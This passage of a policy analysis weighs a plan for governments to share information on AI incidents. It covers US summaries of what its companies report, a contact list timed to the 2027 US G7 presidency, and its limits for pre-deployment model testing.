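Under this arrangement, nobody would have to provide access to an American model. The US government would pass on what it had learned from its companies and decide what to leave out, so the others would have to trust its summaries. Even so, a late or incomplete warning from the US would often be more useful than a prompt one from a government that couldn't identify the model responsible.

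The United States would also benefit, since foreign victims hold evidence its officials need. If the administration wanted credit for the idea, France could let it launch the contact list in 2027, during the US G7 presidency. The American request to wait would then delay the project by a few months rather than end it.

This is the most promising option for handling incidents, but it does little for pre-deployment testing. The six could pursue it alongside the others, exchanging contacts straight away and keeping a place open for the Americans while the Commission and the British institute worked on access to the models.
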